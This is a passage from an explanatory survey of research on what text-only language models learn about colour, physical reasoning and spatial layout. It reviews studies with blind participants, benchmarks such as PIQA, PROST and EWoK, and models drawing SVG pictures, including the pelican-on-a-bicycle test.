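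Blind and sighted participants both gave more colours to objects that had a reason to be colourful. Their answers correlated with a separate group's ratings of how useful many colours would be for each object's purpose, at 0.82 for blind participants and 0.84 for sighted participants. Blind participants explained their answers by what the maker wanted, such as using colours to catch a child's attention. Sighted participants also mentioned books they owned.

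| Compared | All objects | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people with other sighted people | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind with sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4 with blind people | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 with sighted people | 0.50 | 0.23 |

GPT-4 also gave more colours to the objects with a reason to be colourful. The second column is the stricter test because it removes what the two objects in each pair have in common. On this test, GPT-4 agreed clearly with the blind participants. Its correlation with the sighted participants was not significant, but that estimate is imprecise because there were only 30 pairs. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 and blind people learn about colourfulness in partly different ways, and leave open whether the model has anything like a theory of why makers use colour.

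They describe this version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but Ciaccio and Rinaldi count GPT-4 among the models trained on images, so the result is weak evidence about what a model can learn from text alone. The model's explanations are also weak evidence. For the instruction manual, GPT-4's explanation referred to manuals it had supposedly seen. A sighted person would write the same thing, and it doesn't show how the model arrived at its number.

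Large models have an advantage over blind people on individual facts. Hauptman and colleagues note that only about half of blind participants in earlier work called bananas yellow or polar bears white, while GPT-4 can give the colours of aardvarks and axolotls. A system that has processed enormous amounts of text can store facts that a person hears once or never. Hauptman and colleagues also note that smaller language models sometimes choose the colour mentioned most often in text, such as green for bananas, a mistake blind people don't make. So a model's correct answer about an animal's colour is poor evidence of inference, because the model may well have learned it from a sentence that states the colour.

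### What blind people have that models lack

Locke offers a different explanation of why blind people agree with sighted people about shape but not about colour. Blind people have felt round things and long things, so they connect the word "round" with an experience, but "white" only with other words. Kim and colleagues cannot rule this out. A text-only model has never touched anything, so if touch were the whole reason, it should do no better on shape than on colour. Yet Llama-3 also did worst on colour, better on texture and better still on shape. The tasks were different, so the match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that colour is hard to learn from language for reasons other than a lack of touch.

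Touch matters for people. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people used silent gestures to convey words. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or awkward to handle, but about as often for objects that people hold and use. Both groups might mime peeling a banana, for example. In other tasks too, the groups differed most on animals. Kim and colleagues studied only animals, many of which blind people rarely touch, so their results probably understate blind people's knowledge of appearance. This limited contact also makes animals a fairer comparison with a text-only model than spoons or bananas would be.

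*Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* examines whether other senses compensate for missing sight in what words mean to people who lost their sight early in life. A text-only model has no senses, so whatever it has learned about the shapes of cups and tables came from text written by people who had handled cups and walked around tables.

Blind people can also ask questions in conversation, such as what a flamingo looks like, and a friend who knows they are blind may describe things that would otherwise go unsaid. Most of a model's training text was written for readers who can see. The model cannot ask questions during training, and nobody adapts the text to fill gaps in its knowledge.

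Similar answers can also come from different processes. Toro-Hernández and colleagues cite brain-imaging work from 2020 in which blind and sighted people answered questions about colour equally fast, but sighted people made more use of visual areas of the brain. To look for such differences in behaviour, they analysed how 22 blind and 26 sighted Italians described words aloud for a minute. They report that the blind participants' descriptions of visually striking things, such as penguins, took a less predictable course. Their measure is doubtful, however. It is the share of jumps in meaning within each description that are large, and the published formula defines a jump as large if it is at or above the median for that description, so about half the jumps will be large whatever the person says.

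Models also learn from far more language than people do. Llama-3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which would take a person who heard 20,000 words a day about one and a half million years to hear. Blind people learn which animals have feathers from a tiny fraction of that, with the help of touch and of people who answer their questions. A model that gives the same answers may have needed all that text to make up for having neither.

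## Reasoning about physical situations described in words

Knowing that glass is brittle or that a horse is larger than a dog is not enough to answer most practical questions, which are about what happens when objects interact. To test whether a model can answer such questions, researchers describe a scene in a few sentences and ask what will happen next or which plan would work. In a well-known example from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft asked an early version of GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. GPT-4 suggested laying the book flat, arranging the eggs on it in three rows of three, resting the laptop on the eggs, and standing the bottle on the laptop and the nail on the bottle's cap. That version accepted only text, though OpenAI has not disclosed its training data.

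This exact list of objects has probably never appeared in another stacking problem, and the plan meets several demands at once, such as sharing the weight among the eggs and giving the nail a level surface. But one success doesn't show how often GPT-4 would succeed with other objects, or how it arrived at the plan. Many texts advise putting flat things at the bottom, and spreading a weight over several eggs is a common classroom demonstration. Changing one detail would reveal more. With one egg instead of nine, the laptop would tip over, so the same plan would be wrong. Researchers have built large sets of questions that vary such details systematically.

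### Household problems

*PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019) is a collection of questions that each give a practical goal and two possible solutions. One goal, for example, is to separate an egg yolk from the white with a water bottle. The right solution is to squeeze the bottle, press it against the yolk and let go. The wrong solution is to keep pushing, which creates no suction. The question writers took ideas from a website of do-it-yourself instructions. Without this prompting, they kept writing about common tools, such as knives and hammers, and ignored hundreds of other things in their homes. In about 60 per cent of the questions, the two solutions differ by only one or two words.

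Some wrong answers can be recognised by their style. To remove questions with such answers, the team trained BERT on 5,000 questions, fitted simple classifiers to its activations for the rest, and discarded those whose answers were too easy to predict. This left about 16,000 questions for training models and 5,000 for evaluating them. The majority vote among people was right 94.9 per cent of the time. Three text-only models, each trained further on the 16,000 questions, scored 66.8 per cent (BERT), 69.2 per cent (the first GPT) and 77.1 per cent (RoBERTa), compared with 50 per cent for guessing. BERT's score is artificially low because the filter had removed questions that BERT found easy.

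On the questions whose solutions differ by a single word, RoBERTa scored about 90 per cent when that word was "spoon", 75 per cent for "water" and 66 per cent for "freeze". It did little better than guessing when the word was "before", "after", "top" or "bottom". For instance, when asked how to remove a strawberry's stem, it failed to choose pushing a straw through the strawberry from the bottom. As with "large" and "small", the words around "top" and "bottom" give few clues about which is right.

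Bisk and colleagues thought that models trained on large web crawls might one day surpass people on their test, but that matching people this way would not meet their goal, which was for models to learn about the world by interacting with it. A model could also score highly by reading many more household tips.

### Reversing the question

*PROST* (Aroca-Ouellette, Paik and colleagues, 2021) provides no training questions, because a model that trains on questions from the same set may learn the style of the test instead of the physics. Its 18,736 questions come from 14 templates filled with common objects, and they cover ten concepts, such as mass, height and whether an object rolls or breaks. In one question, a person drops a glass, a pillow, a coin and a pen from a balcony, and the model has to choose the one most likely to break. In another, four objects moving at the same speed each hit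 a hockey puck, and the model has to choose the object that sends its puck farthest. The researchers did not measure a human score, but nine people agreed completely on the order of the objects by weight and size, and almost completely on which objects roll, stack or break.

The models, all text-only, did poorly. The best one without extra training on questions averaged 31.8 per cent over all ten concepts, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The order of the objects strongly affected the answers. On average, the T5 models were right 52.4 per cent of the time when the correct object came first in the description, but only 1.9 per cent when it came third.

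The most useful control replaces "most" with "least" or "longest" with "shortest", which should change the answer. On average, a model's accuracy on the two versions differed by 17.6 percentage points. An extreme case is the smaller version of RoBERTa, which averaged a respectable 45.0 per cent on breakable objects but had a gap of 89.6 points. Both versions have the same number of questions, so the two scores x and y satisfy

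x + y = 90.0 and x − y = 89.6

RoBERTa scored 89.8 per cent on one version of the question and 0.2 per cent on the other. A model would get scores like these if it almost always picked the same kind of object, fragile or sturdy, whether the question contained "most" or "least". RoBERTa could tell the two kinds apart but did not use those words to choose between them.

UnifiedQA, a T5 model trained further on reading and science questions, did better. The largest UnifiedQA model scored 81.4 per cent on breakable objects, with a gap of 13.4 points between the two versions of the questions (about 88 and 75 per cent). It averaged only 46.7 per cent across all concepts except sliding. When Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also trained it on PIQA, its PROST scores fell. They suspect that it learned PIQA's style and format rather than the physics that the two tests share.

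They concluded that larger models and more text would bring only marginal gains, because people don't learn physical reasoning from text. But the largest model they tested had about three billion parameters, so this was a long extrapolation.

### Changing the scene

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, changed both the scene and the conclusion. In one of their examples, a piano is in front of Ali. If Ali turns left, the piano ends up on the right, and if Ali turns right, it ends up on the left. The model does not have to answer a question. Instead, the researchers calculate how probable it finds each conclusion T after each scene C, by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities of the conclusion's tokens:

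log P(T | C) = Σ log P(tₖ | C, t₁ … tₖ₋₁)

The model earns half a point for each conclusion that is more probable after the matching scene than after the other. The probabilities below are invented.

| Scene | "The piano is right of Ali." | "The piano is left of Ali." |
|---|---|---|
| The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns left. | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| The piano is in front of Ali. Ali turns right. | 0.006 | 0.040 |

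Each comparison is between the two numbers in a column. In the first column, 0.010 is more than 0.006, and in the second, 0.040 is more than 0.030, so this model gets the full point. It gives "left" a higher probability than "right" after both scenes, perhaps because of how often the words occur in text, but this doesn't affect the score. A model that gave both words a higher probability after the same scene would get half a point. One that only gave "right" a higher probability after another "right" would get nothing. This may be one reason why a baseline that adds up the static vectors of the words in each sentence scored only 39 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

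The team wrote 880 such templates in 11 domains and filled each with five sets of names and objects. They tested 20 text-only models with up to 70 billion parameters and collected ratings from more than a thousand people. The table gives accuracy in per cent overall and for six of the domains.

| Domain | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions, such as helping or insulting | 85.9 | 94.5 | 100.0 |
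| What one can do with a material, such as fold or pour it | 81.6 | 88.5 | 91.1 |
| Physical dynamics, such as rolling or sliding | 70.6 | 92.0 | 83.3 |
| Physical interactions, such as dropping or lifting | 67.2 | 75.9 | 91.0 |
| Physical relations, such as taking up more space | 62.7 | 72.3 | 88.6 |
| Spatial relations, such as left and right | 61.5 | 74.9 | 95.8 |
| All 11 domains | 72.5 | 80.1 | 95.1 |

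Spatial relations were the hardest domain for models on average, but people found them easier than any of the physical domains. People outperformed the models in every domain except physical dynamics, where the small model phi-1.5 did better. That domain has only 15 templates, however, and Microsoft trained phi-1.5 largely on text written by other language models.

Many people also wrongly accepted that a bakery north of someone is to the south once that person turns around. They apparently treated "north" like "in front", confusing a fixed direction with one that depends on which way the person faces, but they still took the turn into account.

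A model's score also depends on how it is tested. When Ivanova and colleagues asked models to rate each scene from 1 to 5, many gave the same number every time. MPT-7B scored 73.3 per cent when the researchers compared probabilities, but only 2 per cent when it had to rate the right pairing higher than the wrong one. So a model can fail a direct question even though its probabilities reflect the scene.

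### Familiar questions and new ones

A model can also do well because the questions were in its training data. PIQA has been public since 2019, so web text collected later may contain its questions and answers. Ivanova and colleagues made accidental copying less likely by requiring users to request access to EWoK and protecting its templates with a password. They also ask developers to disclose any training on EWoK.

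Another safeguard is to use invented objects. If the florp is to the left of the dax, a reader can infer that the dax is to the right of the florp without having read about either. This control works for spatial relations but not for every physical question, since no one can know whether a florp breaks when it falls. Ivanova and colleagues' software supports invented objects, but they did not run that experiment. They did find, however, that changing ordinary names and objects can affect the results. Across the five sets they used, phi-2 scored from 69.6 to 77.1 per cent, while people scored from 94.2 to 95.7.

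*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024) concluded from results on PIQA, PROST and a third written test that language models had not yet reached human level. *Global PIQA* (2025) reported that leading models did well overall on new questions, which more than 350 researchers had written by hand in over 100 languages. On translated questions, however, accuracy differed by up to 68 percentage points between languages. This gap doesn't show that the physical knowledge itself is tied to one language, because a model also has to understand the question, and the weak results came in languages with little text.

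On more difficult physics problems, models' accuracy still depends on the version of the question. In *ABench-Physics* (2025), the text-only DeepSeek-V3 solved 70 per cent of one set of problems in their original form but only 50 per cent when the researchers varied them. All 15 models tested, including several that also learned from images, lost between 19 and 28 percentage points. The calculations are demanding, so the drop may partly reflect errors in working with new values, but it suggests that a score on fixed problems overstates how well a model would handle similar ones.

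*GroundAct* (2025) is closer to everyday physical reasoning, because the models act as agents that carry out tasks in an environment. GLM-5, an earlier relative of GLM-5.3 and probably also text-only, succeeded at 93.5 per cent of direct commands but only 61.7 per cent of tasks that required reasoning about objects' attributes. Of two models that take images, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95.3 and 55.7 per cent on the same tasks, and the older GPT-4o scored 96.6 and 77.8 per cent. Training on images therefore gave no consistent advantage.

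### Where the model puts the objects

Test scores don't show whether a model keeps track of where things are in a scene. *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (2023) cites a 2021 finding that a language model's activations can represent the states and relations of the things a text describes as the text goes on. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* tests whether the activations of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small text-only model, encode the positions of objects. The researchers combined 61 household objects with six spatial relations to make sentences such as "The cup is above the table", and set some objects aside for testing.

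A linear probe identified the relation almost perfectly, even for the new objects. But each sentence names the relation, so the probe may simply have detected that the word "above" occurred earlier in the sentence.

If the model represents spatial relations as directions, the directions for "above" and "below" should be opposites, and "diagonally above and to the right" should be roughly the sum of "above" and "right". Both patterns held well in a small space built from the main differences between the relations, where the sums had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to the measured diagonals. In the full activations, that similarity was only 0.40. "Left" and "right" were nearly exact opposites there (0.96, where 1 is perfect), but "in front" and "behind" were almost unrelated (0.11).

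This may explain why altering the activations worked reliably for "left" but hardly ever for "behind". The researchers suggest that multi-word phrases such as "in front of" are harder to change, but "behind" is a single word and had the worst results.

Even the successful changes may not have moved the object in the model's representation of the scene. The researchers made the change just before the model named the direction, then checked for the right word. A change that only made the word "left" more likely would pass this test. A better test would ask a question whose answer isn't a direction word. Suppose a scene has a cup to the left of a lamp and a book between them. If a change moves the cup to the far right, the model should name the book instead of the cup as the leftmost object. The study also covers only static layouts, so it doesn't show whether the model represents movement or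 an object that goes out of sight.

### Situations or verbal rules

A model might answer questions about a described physical situation by building a representation of the scene and working out the answer from it. It might instead use verbal rules it has learned, such as that a dropped glass breaks or that "A is left of B" implies "B is right of A". Both methods would produce many correct answers, but they should lead to different mistakes.

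If a model represents the scene, its mistakes should depend mainly on the scene. They should be more common when there are more objects or when two weights are nearly equal, and rewording the question should make little difference. If the model relies on verbal rules instead, its mistakes should depend on the wording, such as the order in which objects are mentioned, an unusual name, or "least" in place of "most".

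The models of 2021 made mostly the second kind of mistake. The models that Ivanova and colleagues tested in 2024 were less extreme, but longer items and rarer words still lowered their accuracy. These models also tended to do better where the word-vector baseline did better, while people's scores were not linked to the baseline. Some domains remained harder for the models even after the researchers accounted for length, word frequency and question design, so wording did not explain everything. *SpatialText* (2026) reports a similar weakness in more recent models. Even when a text described a scene completely, accuracy fell on questions about the relative positions of things, and the researchers conclude that models rely mainly on local cues instead of building a coherent layout.

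Some verbal rules are general, however, which makes the two explanations harder to separate. The rule that turning left puts whatever was in front on the right works for a florp as well as a piano. Tests with invented objects therefore exclude memorised facts about pianos, but not this rule. Longer sequences of turns make a better test. If Ali starts out facing a piano and turns left twice, the piano is behind Ali. After three turns it is on the left, and after four it is in front again. A model that only links "turns left" with "on the right" would be wrong in all three cases.

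### Reasoning step by step

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. If Ali faces a piano and turns left three times, such a model can write that the piano is on the right after the first turn, behind Ali after the second and on the left after the third. It needs to apply only one simple rule at a time, and it can read the current state of the scene from its own text. A correct answer is evidence that the model can solve the problem, but weaker evidence that its activations represent the layout of the whole scene.

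In its summary of earlier work, *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that writing out steps helps models with spatial problems in text, but that they remain sensitive to rewording, do worse when a problem combines more relations, and generalise poorly. Most of these studies looked only at answers, which isn't enough to determine whether correct ones came from a structured representation or from shortcuts in the language.

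*ABench-Physics* allows a more direct comparison because it tested DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base. The version of R1 tested solved 77 per cent of the original problems and 55 per cent of the varied ones, while V3 solved 70 and 50 per cent. On a separate, harder set, R1 scored 34.3 per cent and V3 scored 21.5 per cent. R1 scored higher on all three sets, but varying the problems lowered its score by 22 points, about as much as the 20 points V3 lost.

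*SpatialText* attributes the strong performance of the text-only DeepSeek-v3.2 to long chains of reasoning that let it keep track of a scene. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which also writes out its steps, scored only 0.37, compared with 0.75 for Qwen-Flash. The paper suggests that overly formal reasoning gets in the way when a question calls for common sense. Size is another possible explanation, since the R1-Distill models are smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1's written reasoning.

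## Drawing pictures by writing code

A drawing tests many spatial facts and relations at once, because every part needs a position and a size, while a written question usually tests only one. A text-only model can draw because some text consists of drawing instructions. SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a format that web pages use for icons and diagrams, describes shapes by their coordinates and colours. A separate program, such as a web browser, turns this description into a picture. The model doesn't receive the picture, so it has to choose every number without checking the result.

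Interest in such drawings began with *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which also posed the stacking puzzle. Bubeck and colleagues had an early version of GPT-4 draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making figures in scientific documents.

### A bicycle in numbers

This SVG code draws a simple bicycle:

```
<svg viewBox="0 0 200 140" fill="none" stroke="black">
  <line x1="0" y1="120" x2="200" y2="120"/>
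  <circle cx="50" cy="90" r="30"/>
  <circle cx="150" cy="90" r="30"/>
  <polygon points="50,90 90,90 130,50 75,50"/>
  <line x1="90" y1="90" x2="75" y2="50"/>
  <line x1="130" y1="50" x2="150" y2="90"/>
</svg>
```

The first line sets up a canvas 200 units wide and 140 high. Positions start at the top left corner, with x increasing to the right and y increasing downwards. The next line draws the ground at y = 120. The lines after that draw the two wheels, the four outer tubes of the frame, the tube from the pedals to the saddle, and the front fork.

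The lowest point of a circle is at cy + r. For both wheels this is 90 + 30 = 120, so they touch the ground. If the front wheel had a radius of 25, its lowest point would be at 115, and it would be 5 units above the ground. The frame starts at (50, 90), the centre of the rear wheel, and the fork ends at (150, 90), the centre of the front wheel. A fork that ended at (140, 80) would miss the hub by √(10² + 10²), or about 14 units, nearly half the wheel's radius.

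The code contains no word for "touching" or "wheel", so parts touch or form a wheel only if their numbers agree. The model writes the code from beginning to end, so each number limits the later ones. A picture with ten parts has 45 pairs of parts, and any pair can be out of place. By contrast, the land-or-water maps of the world came from thousands of separate answers that didn't have to fit together.

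A bad drawing of a bicycle, like a wrong answer, may come from faulty arithmetic even if the model knows where the pedals go. A good drawing is also ambiguous evidence of knowledge, because the model may have copied one of the many bicycle icons on the web.

### From shapes to scenes

Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, turned the unicorn experiment into a systematic test. They asked models to draw 1,500 simple shapes and arrangements of shapes, 1,000 common objects, and 1,000 scenes from photo captions, such as a chef standing next to a counter with jars. The models drew with TikZ; Matplotlib, a Python library for charts; Turtle, which moves a pen across the screen; and Processing, a language for visual art. Success with several tools would suggest that a model's knowledge of a concept isn't tied to one programming language.

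The main results come from versions of GPT-3.5 and from GPT-4 without image input. Sharma and colleagues call these models text-only, but GPT-4's training may have included images. GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama 2 70B are more clearly text-only, but they did not reliably write code that ran, so the researchers left them out of the main analysis.

The team scored each drawing with CLIP, a vision model that measures how well a picture matches a caption. CLIP ranked the correct caption against the others from the same group, and these ranks correlated at 0.82 with human judgements. Scores were highest for shapes, lower for objects and lowest for scenes. The models could draw a row of bicycles and a birthday cake shaped like a car. They could also draw the same concept in many ways, which is evidence against their having memorised one picture per concept. They did badly on textures, precise shapes, digits,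 specific arrangements of several shapes, and places where objects touch.

Models can draw better than their first attempts suggest. Sharma and colleagues repeatedly showed a model its own code, told it that the code did not accurately represent the concept it had been asked to draw, and asked how it could do better. This feedback contained no information about the picture. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5's drawings were nearly as good as GPT-4's. Extra attempts alone don't explain the improvement, because revising one drawing gave better results than choosing the best of 20 separate ones.

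The researchers then blended about 80,000 of the drawings into 1.3 million images and trained a vision model on these images without labels. They then froze the model and fitted a linear classifier to its output, using real photographs in 1,000 labelled categories.

| Images used to train the network | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (random network) | 4.4% |
| Fractals | 23.9% |
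| Language models' drawings, without GPT-4's | 33.6% |
| All the language models' drawings | 36.2% |
| Textured images from programs written by people | 44.8% |
| Those textured images and all the drawings | 46.0% |
| Real photographs | 55.6% |

The classifier learned what a dog looks like from labelled photographs, while the drawings gave the network more general visual features. Fractals, which depict nothing, also provide many of these features, so only part of the 36.2 per cent can reflect what the language models know about objects. In a second test, the network classified photographs from 100 categories by finding the five photographs most similar to each one. Training on the drawings alone gave a score of 27.4 per cent, and adding them to the textured images raised the score only from 43.2 to 43.4 per cent.

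### Reading a picture from its code

Recognising a picture from its code is a different task from drawing it. A model that draws a bicycle starts with the word "bicycle" and can write the wheels first and then the frame. To recognise a bicycle, the model has to work out from the numbers in the code that two equal circles stand side by side and that lines join their centres.

For this test, Sharma and colleagues had people draw objects and scenes in a program that recorded each step as code. Code from the web is easier to collect, but it often contains comments and names that give the subject away. The models received the code with five possible answers, so guessing would score 20 per cent. GPT-3.5 identified 38.0 per cent of the scenes. All the other scores, including both of GPT-4's, were 23.4 per cent or lower, too close to guessing to count as success with only 162 objects and 113 scenes.

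Sharma and colleagues conclude that models can fail to recognise concepts they draw well, whereas people can recognise what they can draw. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models drew their own versions of each concept but had to recognise versions drawn by people, and they failed mainly on unusual ones. Testing a model on its own code, with comments and revealing names removed, would show whether the problem is recognition itself or the unusual drawings.

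*Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a larger test called SGP-Bench. Its main part has 4,340 four-choice questions about 1,085 SVG pictures. GPT-4o wrote the questions from the rendered pictures, and people checked them. The tested models received only the code. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Type of question | Llama 3.1 405B (text-only) | Mistral Large 2 (text-only) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (also takes images) |
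|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a part | 81.6 | 81.4 | 89.1 |
| Shape of a part | 64.7 | 63.5 | 75.8 |
| Counting | 58.4 | 55.8 | 58.4 |
| Reasoning, such as what an object is for | 38.9 | 40.8 | 52.7 |
| What the picture shows | 37.6 | 38.9 | 50.5 |
| All questions | 58.0 | 57.2 | 67.4 |

Questions about colour are the easiest, probably because the code states the colour and the model only has to find the right part. Questions about what the whole picture shows require the model to combine all the parts, and on these the text-only models did little better than the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

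The models could have memorised SVG files from the web. To check, Qiu and colleagues shifted and rotated the pictures slightly, which changes the coordinates in the code but not what the picture shows. For example, moving the bicycle 7 units right and 4 down moves the rear hub from (50, 90) to (57, 94). Llama's score fell from 58.0 to 57.0 per cent after shifts, and to 54.8 per cent when they also rotated the pictures, so Llama doesn't depend on exact numbers. But the colours and the order of the shapes stay the same, so a model that had memorised a smiley as a yellow circle followed by two black dots and a curve would still pass.

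Qiu and colleagues also report that most models gave the same answer to at least 80 per cent of the altered versions. This consistency means little if the answers are wrong. Gemma 1.1 2B, a small text-only model, was 95 per cent consistent on shifted pictures but answered only 31 per cent of the questions correctly.

Handwritten digits were a much harder test. Each digit was an irregular closed outline, so a "1" was a long thin loop, and no part of the outline had a meaning of its own. Llama 3 70B identified 10.0 per cent of the digits, the same as guessing, and GPT-4o only 13.0 per cent. People easily recognise the same digits when they see them as pictures. The models of 2024 could apparently work with parts such as circles and coloured regions but could not recover a shape from a long list of coordinates.

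In *SVGenius*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 22 models on 2,377 tasks in understanding, editing and generating SVG. They graded 300 icons from a public library as easy, medium or hard by how many paths, control points and complex commands each used. The next table gives accuracy in per cent on perceptual questions (about colours, shapes, numbers and positions) and semantic questions (about an icon's meaning and use).

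| Model | Perceptual, easy | Perceptual, hard | Semantic, easy | Semantic, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only) | 74.2 | 44.4 | 74.2 | 55.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (text-only) | 67.7 | 24.4 | 50.5 | 51.1 |
| GPT-4o (also takes images) | 82.7 | 42.2 | 67.9 | 64.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (also takes images) | 80.3 | 33.3 | 77.8 | 71.1 |

On perceptual questions, the two models that take images lead only on easy icons. Every score for hard icons is a multiple of 1/45, so there were probably 45 questions of each kind. With so few questions, a gap of a few points between two models means little. The drop in perceptual scores from easy to hard icons is much larger and occurs in all four models.

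### When a vision model gives the marks

*SVGenius* also had models draw icons from descriptions. On its measure of how well a drawing matches the description, DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.4 on easy icons and 83.1 on hard ones, slightly above GPT-4o (91.0 and 82.8) and below Claude 3.7 Sonnet (92.9 and 88.0). Chen, Dong and colleagues nevertheless write that multimodal models consistently generate better drawings than text-only ones. Both figures they cite are for GPT-4o, which did better when given a picture to reproduce than when given only a description. This shows that having a picture to copy helps, but the comparison doesn't include any model trained without pictures.

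Models differ more on more complicated requests. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents SGP-GenBench, which includes 3,200 prompts that combine objects with colours, shapes, textures, positions and numbers. Another model scored how well each drawing matched its prompt, from 0 to 100. DeepSeek-R1, a text-only model, averaged 57.4. Two models that also take images, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on, averaged 48.3 and 84.8 respectively.

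Depth was harder for models than flat layout. DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.3 on relations such as left and right, but 43.8 on three-dimensional ones. SVG paints later shapes over earlier ones, so a model drawing a cyclist from the side must write the far leg before the frame and the near leg after it. Models were also better at drawing seven objects than at drawing three apples and four bananas.

The text-only Qwen2.5-7B scored only 8.8 at first. Chen, Zhang and colleagues then trained it by trial and error. For each caption, the model wrote several SVG programs, and a renderer turned them into pictures. SigLIP, a vision model similar to CLIP, compared each picture with the caption, and the program earned

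reward = (cosine similarity of picture and caption + 1) ÷ 2

For example, a similarity of 0.2 earned 0.6, and a program that failed to render earned nothing. Training raised the probability of programs that scored above their group's average. Afterwards, the model scored 60.8, more than DeepSeek-R1. It divided a motorcycle into eight parts instead of four, placed them more accurately, and added details that nobody had requested, such as sprinkles on a cake.

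After this training, Qwen2.5-7B is no longer strictly text-only, because it received thousands of scores from a model that had learned from pictures, though it never received a picture itself. Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe the process as transferring visual knowledge. They extrapolate that an early version of the model would need between a million and 100 million attempts at each caption to match later versions by luck. The feedback therefore did more than select drawings the model could already produce easily, though it may have taught drawing technique as well as how things look.

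Language models can also learn visual knowledge from written descriptions of images. Qiu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 55,000 examples based on GPT-4o's descriptions of rendered pictures, and its accuracy on SVG questions rose from about 47 to 51 per cent. Because GPT-4o had processed the pictures themselves, the gain can't be credited to human writing alone.

### A pelican on a bicycle

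The best-known drawing test began as a joke. In *Pelicans on a bicycle* (2024), Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, asked 16 models to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". He chose this prompt because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no such SVG file existed for a model to copy. He has since repeated the test with most major releases, usually judging one drawing per model by eye.

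In late 2025, text-only models still had trouble with unusual drawing requests. *LLM SVG Generation Benchmark* (Willison, 2025) describes Tom Gally's test of 30 such prompts. When asked for a butterfly inspecting a steam engine, DeepSeek V3.2-Exp drew a floating brown pill with a hint of a chimney. Gemini 3 Pro, which also accepts images as input, drew the best steam engine.

By 2026, models that accept only text could draw good pelicans. The best example is GLM-5.2's drawing in Willison (2026), *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*. It shows a pelican in a red scarf on a convincing bicycle with turning wheels and pedals, although the pelican's feet do not stay on the pedals. Tencent's Hy3 could not process images either; its successor was the first in the line to do so. Willison's *155 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”* includes Hy3's drawing of a pelican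 with long legs stretched down to the pedals. Claude Sonnet 5, which accepts images, drew a bird that looked more like a goose.

A model can correct a picture by reasoning about the code, without any image of the result. In an example from the same collection, GLM-5.1, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, added an animation that moved the pelican to the top left corner. Willison told the model that the bird was off the screen at the top right. With no picture to check, the model repeated his mistake about the corner, but it correctly explained that the animation was overriding the instruction that positioned the bird. Its new code put the pelican back on the bicycle.

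Developers may be tempted to train their models for a famous test. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?* (2025), Willison argued that developers who did this would get caught, because he would try other animals and vehicles. An OpenAI employee denied training for such drawings. GLM-5.2 looks suspicious by Willison's standard, because its opossum on an electric scooter was hardly recognisable. But GLM-5.1 had drawn an excellent opossum, and with only one drawing of each, chance could explain the difference.

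In a larger check, *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) had seven models draw eight animals on six vehicles. Each model drew every combination three times, for a total of 1,008 pictures. Two of the models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, take only text. Another language model rated the pictures from 1 to 5. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, bicycles fifth of the six vehicles, and pelicans on bicycles 42nd of the 48 combinations.

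Since pelicans and bicycles may be hard to draw, Castillo also estimated how much better each model drew the pelican-and-bicycle combination than its other drawings would predict. GLM-5.2 had the largest advantage, 0.35 points, but this could be due to chance. The margin of error averaged about 0.6 points, so the test could miss a modest amount of special training on that combination. It also can't detect training on SVG drawings in general, which Castillo reports that Google does openly. If a developer used feedback like SigLIP's in such training, a model that accepts only text could have learned to draw pelicans partly from pictures.

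### Copied parts and new joins

An original picture may still consist of copied parts, such as a bicycle icon from one web page and a bird from another. A model can also learn from ordinary prose which parts to draw. In *GLM 5*, a transcript that Willison posted in February 2026, the model first lists a pelican's large beak with a pouch, large wings and webbed feet, and then the parts of the bicycle. Neither such a list nor a separate drawing of a bird or a bicycle specifies how long the legs must be to reach from the saddle to the pedals.

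The joins between parts are therefore more informative than the parts, and models often get them wrong. GLM-5.2's pelican lost contact with the pedals, and Sharma and colleagues found that earlier models had trouble where objects touch. In Castillo's experiment, two-thirds of the bicycles had a missing or disconnected part, such as a frame that didn't reach both axles. Bicycle icons with correct frames are easy to find on the web, so models don't seem to be simply copying one. Experiments that vary the training data are needed to determine how much models depend on having seen such code.

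A request with unusual proportions would make copying harder still. Suppose the rear wheel must be twice as large as the front one, with both on the ground at y = 120. If the rear wheel has a radius of 40 and the front wheel a radius of 20, their hubs must be at y = 80 and y = 100. The frame must slope to meet both hubs, and the rider's legs must fit the new position of the pedals. A model that only changed the radii in a remembered icon, leaving both hubs at y = 90, would sink the rear wheel 10 units into the ground and leave the front wheel 10 units above it.

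## Comparing the internal spaces of text-only and vision models

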